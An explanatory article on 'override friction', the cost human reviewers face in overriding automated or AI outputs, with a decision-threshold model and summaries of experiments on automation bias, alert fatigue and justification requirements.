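# Override friction: how the cost of overriding an AI system affects human oversight

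## What is override friction?

Override friction is the extra time, effort, permission or personal risk involved in acting against an automated system's output instead of accepting it. Organisations that automate decisions often give someone the power to refuse or reverse the software's output. That person may miss a mistake, or may notice it and let it through because correcting it would be too slow, difficult or risky for them.

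Two invented cases show how much override friction can vary. A benefits official opens an application, and the screen shows a recommendation to refuse it. The official can accept the recommendation and close the file with one click, but must write a paragraph of reasons to reject it before the file will close. In a hospital, a doctor orders an antibiotic, and a pop-up appears because the patient's record lists an allergy. The doctor knows the entry is an old mistake, so she dismisses the pop-up with one click and prescribes the drug.

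Overriding a system here means acting against its output by rejecting its recommendation, reversing its decision, dismissing its warning or stopping it. The reviewer is whoever has the power to accept or override the output, which includes the doctor responding to the pop-up, even though she might not call herself a reviewer. The system may use machine learning or a few fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both.

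Human oversight means that people watch an automated system and can correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Overriding a single output is one way to intervene. Others include passing a case up the hierarchy and having the system retrained.

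### Two directions of override

The benefits official receives an answer and may refuse it, while the doctor reaches her own answer first and then receives an objection. Designers of decision software have long distinguished between these arrangements. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for Canada's defence research agency, contrasts expert systems, which take in a problem and produce a solution, with critiquing systems, which also take in the user's solution and produce comments on it. Irandoust notes that users of an expert system have to accept or reject a solution that they did not help work out and may not fully understand. The doctor has already thought about her patient and only needs to decide whether she learns anything new from the warning.

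Override friction is the extra effort it takes to depart from a system's output rather than go along with it, and it can be positive or negative. It is positive for the official, who has to write a paragraph to depart from the output but can accept it with one click. It is negative for the doctor, who can dismiss the warning in a second, whereas heeding it would mean cancelling the order and choosing another drug, which might take several minutes. The design of the screen therefore pushes her towards overriding.

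It also follows that extra work does not always add friction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among the known remedies for careless review, a rule that reviewers document a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Under such a rule, the official would write a paragraph either way. She would have more work overall, but refusing the recommendation would take her little more effort than accepting it, unless she began pasting the same stock sentence under every acceptance.

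### What overriding can cost

The official's paragraph adds effort, the simplest kind of override friction. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that one of the available answers often requires extra work, such as writing a justification or answering a follow-up question. Survey researchers know that people tend to work out which answer brings the extra questions and give the other one.

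Delay can matter even when the reviewer does almost no extra work. A radiologist who doubts a program's all-clear can send the scan for a second reading, but the patient then waits until the evening for a result.

Some overrides need permission. Hospital software often distinguishes soft stops, which are warnings the user can dismiss alone (sometimes after giving a reason), from hard stops, which the user cannot pass at all or can pass only with another person's approval. A doctor who meets a hard stop at night may have to phone a pharmacist. The need for permission can also be informal. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared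 scrutiny from their superiors.

Reviewers may also hold back from overriding, the EDPS notes, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves to have been right. Suppose the official grants a benefit against the recommendation and the applicant turns out to be ineligible. The file contains her name and the paragraph she wrote. If she had instead accepted a wrong refusal, she could have blamed the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts reviewers as having authority only if overriding does not hurt their careers under a throughput metric, meaning a target for the number of cases handled. A manager who ranks staff by files closed per hour penalises overrides because they take longer.

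The last kind of cost comes from effects that are hard to undo. Suppose an engineer is supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, as it moves customer records between two databases, and she sees an error halfway through. If she stops the agent, the records are left split across both databases and somebody must sort them out by hand. If she lets it finish, the error spreads. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite the costly or irreversible consequences of agents' mistakes as a reason to supervise agents while they run. Those consequences also make a late override costly.

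### Checking and acting

The cost of checking an output is separate from the cost of acting on the check. Before the official can disagree with a recommendation, she has to read the file, which may take far longer than writing the paragraph. In *Sludge and transaction costs*, Shahab and Lades (2021) sort the burdens that people meet in dealing with firms and public offices into search, evaluation, implementation and psychological costs. Finding and weighing the evidence (search and evaluation) are part of checking, while carrying out the decision (implementation) is part of acting. Psychological costs, such as stress or humiliation, can arise in either.

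A conscientious reviewer checks an output whether they end up accepting or overriding it, so the effort of checking cancels out of the difference that defines override friction. That effort still matters, because a reviewer can avoid it by accepting outputs unread. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software for security flaws, summarises earlier research on how the effort of checking affects people. A systematic review of clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians warnings, risk scores or recommendations about a patient) identified this effort as one factor in whether wrong advice leads users to make errors. Other work found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone.

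The two costs need different remedies. Clearer evidence on the screen will help an official who cannot tell whether the recommendation is sound, but it will not help one who can tell and fears her manager's reaction. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat identifying a faulty output and deciding whether to override it as separate parts of error detection, and they say that intervening requires both understanding and control.

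*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an influential list by Sterz and colleagues of four conditions for effective oversight: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it), self-control (being in charge of one's own actions, so not exhausted or drunk) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Checking that takes a lot of effort plainly damages epistemic access, but the effect of making it harder to act is less easy to assign to one condition. An official who must write a paragraph for every refusal still has causal power and may start the morning with excellent intentions, but both are probably weaker by the fortieth file.

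### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Override friction overlaps with two better-known ideas, and writers on oversight often confuse it with them. One is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the tendency "to overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". It leads people to miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow wrong advice (errors of commission). The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

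*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, uses a measure proposed in a 2012 review. It counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly, then sees a wrong output and switches to it. This measure captures changes of mind, but friction can affect what reviewers do without changing their minds. For example, an official may be certain that a recommendation is wrong and accept it anyway because eleven files are waiting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that trust guides a person's intention to rely on a system, but what the person then does also depends on saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk.

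The two look identical in the log, which shows a wrong output and an acceptance in both cases. Telling them apart requires the reviewer's own opinion, recorded before the output appeared or given in confidence afterwards. Time pressure is a particularly unclear case. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, some studies report that people rely more on automation when time is short, and others that they rely on it less.

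Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings unread after seeing too many irrelevant ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety service, reports that the monitors at 66 intensive-care beds in one academic hospital generated more than two million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. Most alerts from hospital systems have no clinical importance, so clinicians are right to ignore most of them, but they then ignore the critical ones as well.

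Researchers measure this habit poorly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and that one used the number of alerts. Many studies use the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers override, as a proxy. Ray and colleagues explain that this is risky because a tired clinician who has stopped reading should dismiss every type of alert at about the same rate, but in one study they cite, the rates differed a good deal between types. This suggests that clinicians were reading the alerts and sometimes misjudging them. In an interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician explained dismissing an alert about resuscitation after opening a chart for one specific purpose, because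 "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority".

Fatigue of this kind usually leads to too much overriding, and friction to too little. But fatigue can also lead to too little overriding when people use AI agents. Users have to approve step after step, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A tired doctor who dismisses a warning and a tired programmer who approves an agent's next command are probably both doing whatever gets rid of the prompt fastest. If so, they stop reading because they are tired, and they choose the option with the least friction.

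### Missed errors and mistaken overrides

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. A missed error is a wrong output that the reviewer lets stand. A mistaken override is a correct output that the reviewer changes. Beck and colleagues, who call these undercorrection and overcorrection, lay out the possibilities as a grid:

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer goes along** | Right result | Missed error |
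| **Reviewer overrides** | Mistaken override | Error caught |

The rate of missed errors is the number of wrong outputs the reviewer accepted, divided by all wrong outputs. The rate of mistaken overrides is the number of correct outputs the reviewer rejected, divided by all correct outputs. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and overrides 14. Her override rate is 14% regardless of which 14 she overrides, but the other two rates vary. If 10 of the 14 were wrong, she missed 50% of the errors (10 of 20) and rejected 5% of the correct outputs (4 of 80). If all 14 were wrong, she missed 30% of the errors (6 of 20) and rejected no correct outputs.

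The override rate is a poor measure of how well people reviewed. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of digital systems in nursing, distinguishes the act of overriding from fatigue, inattention and unsafe care. A nurse may override an alert because it duplicates an earlier one, or because the patient is a known exception.

Which mistake does more harm depends on the setting. For the benefits official, missing an error is worse, because someone entitled to support goes without it. With warnings, the greater danger is often a mistaken override. AHRQ PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". Higher friction should reduce both good and bad overrides, and the balance between them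 depends on how reviewers weigh that friction, which the next section models formally.

### Other names for the same thing

"Override friction" is a descriptive label, not a settled term. Researchers in several fields study all or part of the same thing under other names. Human-factors specialists, who began with cockpits and control rooms, speak of misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* traces this pair of terms to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997. Survey methodologists study dependent verification, in which one person checks a code that someone or something else has already assigned to a survey answer, and Beck and colleagues borrow their framework from that research. The nursing review counts "interaction cost" as part of the burden of an alert. Economists have written about transaction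 costs since the 1930s, and Shahab and Lades connect that work to the newer study of "sludge".

These names imply judgements about whether friction is good or bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions", such as paperwork, that take people's time or money. Shahab and Lades observe that, on this definition, the best amount of sludge is none. Researchers in human-computer interaction tend to see friction more favourably. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) presents friction as a resource for interrupting automatic behaviour, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic friction" for people who supervise AI agents, for instance by having them record their own view before they see the agent's. Recording a view first mostly adds to the work of forming a judgement, whether or not the person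 ends up agreeing with the agent, so it need not make overriding harder.

The term "override friction" does not imply that the friction is good or bad. Having to write a paragraph to override the system may wear the official down until she accepts refusals she knows are wrong. It may also stop her from carelessly rejecting a correct recommendation.

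## How does the cost of overriding change a reviewer's decision?

A reviewer who doubts an output has two possible mistakes to weigh, and override friction makes one of the choices dearer whichever way the output turns out. A small model shows how strong that effect can be. Take the benefits official again, with a recommendation to refuse on her screen. Her decision depends on six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
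|---|---|---|
| p | her estimate of the probability that the output is wrong | varies |
| L | loss from a missed error | 100 |
| M | loss from a mistaken override | 100 |
| s | share of these losses that she bears herself | 0.1 |
| k | her cost of overriding | 0, 5 or 10 |
| a | her cost of accepting | 0 |

The costs can be measured in any unit, such as minutes of the official's time, as long as it is the same for all of them. Most of the loss falls on the applicant or on public funds. The official bears a tenth of it, through blame, rework or guilt.

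### The override threshold

If she accepts, she pays a, and with probability p she also bears her share of a missed error. Her expected cost is a + spL. If she overrides, she pays k, and with probability 1 − p she bears her share of a mistaken override, which comes to k + s(1 − p)M. Overriding costs her less when

k + s(1 − p)M < a + spL,

which rearranges to

p > (sM + k − a) / (s(L + M)).

The right-hand side is her override threshold, which equals (10 + k) / 20 with the values in the table. When overriding has no cost (k = 0), the threshold is 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. At k = 5, she has to be more than 75% sure that it is wrong. At k = 10, the threshold reaches 1, which no probability can exceed, so she never overrides, even when she knows that the refusal is wrong. Overriding would then add as much to her losses as it saves her,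 because her whole share of the loss from a missed error is also 10.

The threshold is the sum of two terms, M / (L + M) and (k − a) / (s(L + M)). The first depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. The second is the friction, which grows as the official's share of the losses, s, shrinks. If she bore all the losses (s = 1), her threshold at k = 5 would be 0.525 instead of 0.75. Her employer should want roughly the same threshold, counting her time as an expense. Most of the distortion therefore arises because she bears the full burden of overriding but only part of the losses from an error.

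The costs k and a affect the threshold only through their difference. If the official must write a paragraph whichever way she decides, k and a are both 5 and the threshold returns to 0.5. For the doctor with the outdated allergy warning, k is less than a. Suppose dismissing the warning costs her nothing and heeding it costs 5. Her threshold is then (10 − 5) / 20, or 0.25, so she dismisses the warning if she thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that it is wrong. If heeding it cost 10, her threshold would be 0 and she would dismiss the warning if she had any doubt about it.

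### Why friction discourages checking

The official also has to decide whether to open the file at all. Suppose that a fraction q of the recommendations is wrong, that a perfect check costs her e, and that accepting is free. If she accepts unread, she expects to bear sqL. If she checks, she pays e every time and k on the fraction that turns out to be wrong. Checking pays only if

q(sL − k) > e.

When 5% of recommendations are wrong and overriding is free, she will check a recommendation if the check costs no more than 0.5. That limit falls to 0.25 at k = 5 and to zero at k = 10. At k = 5 she would still correct every error she found, because she would be certain of it and the threshold for overriding is 0.75. But she would find fewer errors, because the cost of overriding makes checking less worthwhile. If the cost of a check varied evenly between 0 and 1 across her files, she would check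 half of them when overriding was free and a quarter at k = 5, and catch errors in the same proportions. Her manager might blame inattention and send her for training, even though the drop is caused by the form she has to fill in to override.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar condition from a richer model. In it, a worker can do a task by hand, accept an AI system's result unchecked, or check that result. A worker who finds an error must redo the task, so the cost of redoing it reduces the value of finding the error. Small differences between workers can lead to large differences in behavior. Someone slightly slower at the manual task may switch from doing all of it herself to accepting the AI's work unchecked, even without any bias or misunderstanding. A more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at checking,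 because they hand over tasks they would have done better alone.

Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician in a published data set. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 of 38 and took about a third less time. Under the fitted model, this clinician has a 9% chance of detecting an error by the AI. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but it illustrates the kind of trade between accuracy and time that the model describes.

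Checking can also be a matter of degree. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats it as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises with the minutes spent. Checking then stops paying once the system's error rate falls below

average search time / (cost of an escaped error − cost of repairing a found one).

With a search time of 5 minutes, a loss of 600 minutes from each escaped error and a repair time of 10 minutes, this rate is about 0.85%. Raising the repair time to 300 minutes roughly doubles it. If the reviewer counts only a tenth of the loss from an escaped error, as the official does, the rate is 10% even with the original 10-minute repair. For a reviewer who checks for the best length of time, it is also the rate at which errors get through, as long as the system errs at least that often. A longer repair time therefore lets more errors through, while a more accurate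 system shortens the review but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate falls below this rate.

A reviewer's time also matters more when other tasks are waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models workflows in which people review AI drafts, and includes the delay that each minute of review imposes on the tasks behind it. Reviewers in the model check more when a draft looks risky or a missed error would be serious, and less when congestion makes their time scarcer. A ten-minute override delays the queue in the same way, so a backlog raises both e and k.

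### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

Earlier experiments had found that showing people an AI's explanation did not stop them from accepting wrong answers, and some researchers blamed cognitive bias. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people choose whether to engage with a task by weighing the effort against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. On their account, an explanation that takes as much effort to check as the task itself doesn't change that trade-off.

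The researchers ran five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

In the first study, the drawn path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), which took the most effort to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium mazes as well. In the second study, some participants received the path as written directions, which are tedious to follow on a maze. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than people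 who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

A small exploratory study then made errors obvious by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth study, 114 participants earned a bonus of 1 cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. In the last study, 76 people chose whether to work with an explanation for less pay or without one for more pay. They gave up more pay for explanations in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for drawn paths than for written directions.

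The drawn path lowers e and the bonus raises sL, and both changed people's decisions in the direction the inequality predicts. The studies did not vary k, since participants answered by picking an exit whether or not they agreed with the AI. The setting also favored the theory, because the stakes were low and every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. Mistakes in benefits files are rarely that easy to see.

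### When some friction helps

In the model so far, every increase in k above a makes the official's decisions worse. That result depends on her estimates being accurate, and on her weighing the two mistakes as her employer would. If she is too sure of herself, friction can help. Here is an invented case with 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

| Override friction | Errors caught | Mistaken overrides | Errors remaining |
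|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| Moderate | 30 | 10 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Severe | 5 | 0 | 45 + 0 = 45 |

Without a reviewer, 50 errors would remain. A reviewer who can override freely makes matters worse here, because only 40 of her 100 overrides are right. Someone who estimated the chance of error accurately and overrode only when it exceeded 0.5 would be right more than half the time, so she either overestimates that chance or cares more about missed errors than about mistaken overrides. Moderate friction removes 60 of her overrides, 50 of which were mistaken. Severe friction removes another 35, 25 of which were right.

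This works only if she tends to be more confident in her good overrides than in her bad ones. Friction deters the overrides she is least sure of, which in the example are mostly bad. If she were equally sure of her good and bad overrides, friction would remove both in the same proportion, and the best policy would be to forbid overriding altogether.

The ranking also depends on counting both mistakes as equally harmful. If a missed error did five times as much harm as a mistaken override, no friction and moderate friction would tie. If it did more than five times as much harm, no friction would be better, and this may well be the case at the benefits office.

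### Recommendations that are costly to deviate from

A designer who cannot remove the friction may still be able to change the recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this problem in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their main example, a judge must either release a defendant, the risky choice, or detain him, the safe one, and an algorithm recommends one or the other. The algorithm has learned from many past cases, while the judge has heard the defendant answer questions, so each has information the other lacks. The judge and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is, but the judge bears an extra penalty if she overrides the recommendation and is wrong.

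Suppose a judge counts each mistake as a loss of 1. Without a penalty for overriding the AI system, she releases the defendant if she puts the risk at one half or less. If wrongly releasing him against the system's advice adds another loss of 1, she releases him only if she puts the risk at one third or less.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such a penalty. The first is institutional. A bad outcome attracts more scrutiny when someone ignored a warning, and this scrutiny is lopsided because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. The second is psychological. People tend to feel losses from a reference point more strongly than gains, and the recommendation may become that point. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the penalty equals the extra 1 in the example.

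A larger penalty makes the judge follow the recommendation more often and rely less on information that only she has. Her decisions get worse or, at best, stay the same. In extreme cases, such as when the penalty is very high and the algorithm has far less information than she does, her decisions are worse than if she had received no recommendation. Without the penalty, a recommendation that she understood correctly could never make her decisions worse on average. The penalty distorts her decisions most in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the outcome does not expect to be penalized.

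The official's paragraph works differently, because she has to write it even when she is right. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a flat cost of this kind in an extension of their model. Their main results still hold, but the decision-maker may now follow a recommendation that she knows to be wrong, as the official does at k = 10. They also note an exception that fits the overconfident reviewer. If the decision-maker already weighs the two mistakes differently from the designer, a cost of deviating can improve decisions by bringing them closer to what the designer wants.

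Their first piece of advice is to give the distorting recommendation less often. If judges are very reluctant to release a defendant against the algorithm's advice, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise have recommended detention. The proof covers small penalties and requires some technical conditions.

They also advise withholding the output when the algorithm is least certain. The judge then faces no penalty for deciding either way, and can infer from the missing output that the risk is middling. With this third option, a designer can always find a policy that does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone. Withholding is harder to justify when the judge sees a numerical risk score, because hiding the middling scores removes information. A judge who faced no penalty for contradicting the score would only be worse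 off without it, but one who is afraid to contradict it can gain more from deciding freely than from seeing the score.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a later online experiment that tested several algorithm designs on 1,083 people playing a hiring game. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Every engineer was a good hire, but only 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were. Without advice, people decided correctly 69.5% of the time. An algorithm designed to predict as accurately as possible on its own raised this to 76.2%, and a version that withheld some of its advice raised it to 78.8%.

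The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that ignored engineers and was designed to advise on the other two groups. It therefore recommended against some good engineers, but participants knew these recommendations were wrong and often overrode them. They departed from the algorithm's advice in 25.6% of decisions, compared with 19.7% for the purely predictive algorithm. A version that also withheld some advice scored 80.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

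The game added no friction to disagreeing, so it tested the design advice but not the effect of friction. But the winning algorithm depended on people rejecting some of its output. It would probably have done much worse in an office where each rejection required a written paragraph and a signature.

### Habit, fatigue and misjudged confidence

All these models leave out habit, because they describe a reviewer who makes each decision afresh. If the official's employer stopped requiring the paragraph, her threshold in the formula would return to 0.5 at once, but after two years of clicking "accept" she might go on clicking it. She would also have a poor idea of how often the system errs, because people who rarely check find few mistakes. Her estimate of q would drift down, so she would check even less.

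Reviewers can lose a lot of time by misjudging a system's accuracy. In one of Lijo's worked examples, a reviewer who thinks the system errs ten times less often than it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes on net because of the extra errors. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

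Making outputs easier to check may raise reviewers' confidence without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

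The assumption that checks are perfect is also a simplification. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have severe consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the cost of verifying a highly accurate system can rise as its errors become scarcer. In the inequality above, q would fall while e rose, and both changes discourage checking. The cost of a check also depends on how long the reviewer has been working. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing degrades the capacities it requires.

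Some people override when the formula predicts that they will not. An official who thinks a refusal is unjust may write her paragraph however long it takes. Her decision can be made to fit the model by assuming that other people's losses weigh on her conscience and raising s, but any behaviour can be made to fit if s is adjusted after the fact. A fair test therefore has to change k and hold everything else constant.

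## What happens in experiments when disagreeing takes more effort?

Beck and colleagues came close to a test of this kind. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly read from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. A randomly selected half also had to find and type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. Accepting a figure took one click for everyone.

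The researchers wrote the "AI" figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Everyone checked the same ten tables. The researchers used the first three to test whether early impressions of the AI matter. The results come from the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

### Why accuracy did not fall

Participants who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more errors but made fewer mistaken overrides, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). In a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent, they still made fewer corrections and fewer mistaken overrides, but their accuracy was no different. The paper's abstract stresses the missed errors and omits the reduction in mistaken overrides, which makes the extra step sound worse than the results suggest.

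Accuracy could hold steady because it counts both mistakes equally. With four wrong figures and three right ones, each one-point rise in the percentage of missed errors lowers accuracy by 4/7 of a point, and each one-point drop in mistaken overrides raises it by 3/7. Suppose, hypothetically, that missed errors rose by 1 point and mistaken overrides fell by 6. Accuracy would rise by 2 points, but the extra step would still do more harm than good if a missed error were more than four and a half times as bad as a mistaken override.

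There were also many mistaken overrides to prevent. One table came with a correct figure, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Someone who wrongly rejects a figure and then has to search the table for a better one may find none and change their mind. If this happened often, the requirement not only added effort but also made people test their objection before registering it. Requiring a manager's signature for every override would add effort without that test, and might prevent fewer mistaken overrides.

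Some errors were hard to catch whether or not disagreeing took more effort. Participants caught 82% of errors in how a figure was written, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions.

Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work where having to correct errors discourages people from flagging them. One group would judge whether each figure is right, and another would correct the figures the first group rejected. Rejecting a figure would then take the first group no more effort than accepting it.

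### Bonuses and attitudes to AI

Half of the participants in the emissions study could also win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure of performance. Participants may already have been doing their best on a difficult task, or the prize may have been too small or seemed too hard to win.

Other experiments have found that financial incentives help. In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that monetary stakes raised the share of correct answers among people who saw AI advice. These results may differ from the null result partly because a prize for the top tenth gives most people little reason to take more care over any one answer. The null result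 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if reviewers bore more of the consequences of each error.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. Of the 2,784 participants, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation in a separate survey at least a week before the task. Those with more favourable views missed more errors. The sceptics corrected more figures, including some that were right, but were still more accurate overall. It made no difference whether the first three figures a participant saw were all right or all wrong.

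Sceptical participants had an advantage in this task because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If 95% of the figures had been right, habitually doubting them would have led to many more mistaken overrides for each extra error caught. Participants also already held their attitudes before the experiment, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results.

### Justifying agreement as well as disagreement

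In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) added work to both agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. Students on a data science course at a US university spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal. The language model GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant source of data, a third gave a wrong interpretation of what the results might mean, and the fourth proposed an unsuitable structure.

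In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. In another, 64 students did the same but also wrote a brief reason for every decision. The students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing reasons was thus associated with fewer missed errors and no increase in mistaken overrides, whereas the participants who had to correct the emissions figures made fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other.

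Extra clicks alone do not seem to have made students less likely to accept every suggestion. A third group of 62 students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Among those who also wrote reasons, 16% did, although the difference between these last two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

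In the model from the previous section, adding equal effort to both options doesn't change the threshold for overriding, so the improvement more likely came from checking. A student who has to write about a suggestion has a reason to read it, and notices some of the flaws by doing so. Tao and colleagues cannot separate the effect of writing a reason from that of the extra time it takes. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, though general suspicion should have led them to reject more of the sound ones too.

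Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. They approved flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some wrote "Not really necessary" under every flawed suggestion they rejected. Only 14 of the students who rejected the suggestion with the fabricated theory questioned whether its claims were true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. These 18 count as having caught the error, but they might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their case.

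The emissions study and the writing study provide only indirect evidence that organisations should ask for reasons for both accepting and overriding an AI output, or for neither. The studies differ in much more than which option took extra work. One required a replacement value and the other a reason, and they used different people, tasks and kinds of error. A direct test would give four groups the same outputs and require a reason only for overriding in the first group, only for accepting in the second, for both in the third and for neither in the fourth.

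### Paying people to answer for themselves

An employer could also reward people for the effort of disagreeing, without changing how much effort it takes. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When Thinking Pays Off*. Their 180 online participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants could accept the AI's label immediately or go to another screen and choose among 16 categories themselves.

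The researchers divided them into three groups of 60, with different pay:

- The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it.
- The second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves.
- The third group earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

Participants in the first group accepted the AI's label without trying the task in 51% of cases. This fell to 13% in the second group and 20% in the third, but accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the first group, 63.2% in the second and 65.3% in the third. Holstein and colleagues report that both accuracy differences from the first group are statistically significant. But each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small for an ordinary comparison of groups this size to distinguish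 from chance. As expected, the third group showed a larger gain on pictures that people usually classify better than the AI, scoring 57% against 50% in the first group.

Some participants collected the bonus without thinking for themselves, by going to the second screen and entering the label the AI had just shown them. The rate of self-entered answers that matched the AI's label was 17% in the first group and 45% in the second. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they chose to "solve" pictures to get the extra payment. An employer who looked only at how rarely they pressed "accept" would have overestimated their independence.

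### When following the system is embarrassing

Agreeing with a system can also have a social downside. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 online participants to classify 50 blurred images. They answered first, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Overriding it meant keeping their own answer when the two differed.

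All participants had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was right. Half of them also knew that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. These participants switched in about 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% in the other group, and their final answers were less accurate (78.2% correct, compared with 80.9%). The caller was a stranger who could not change their pay, but 42 of the 110 people expecting the review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group.

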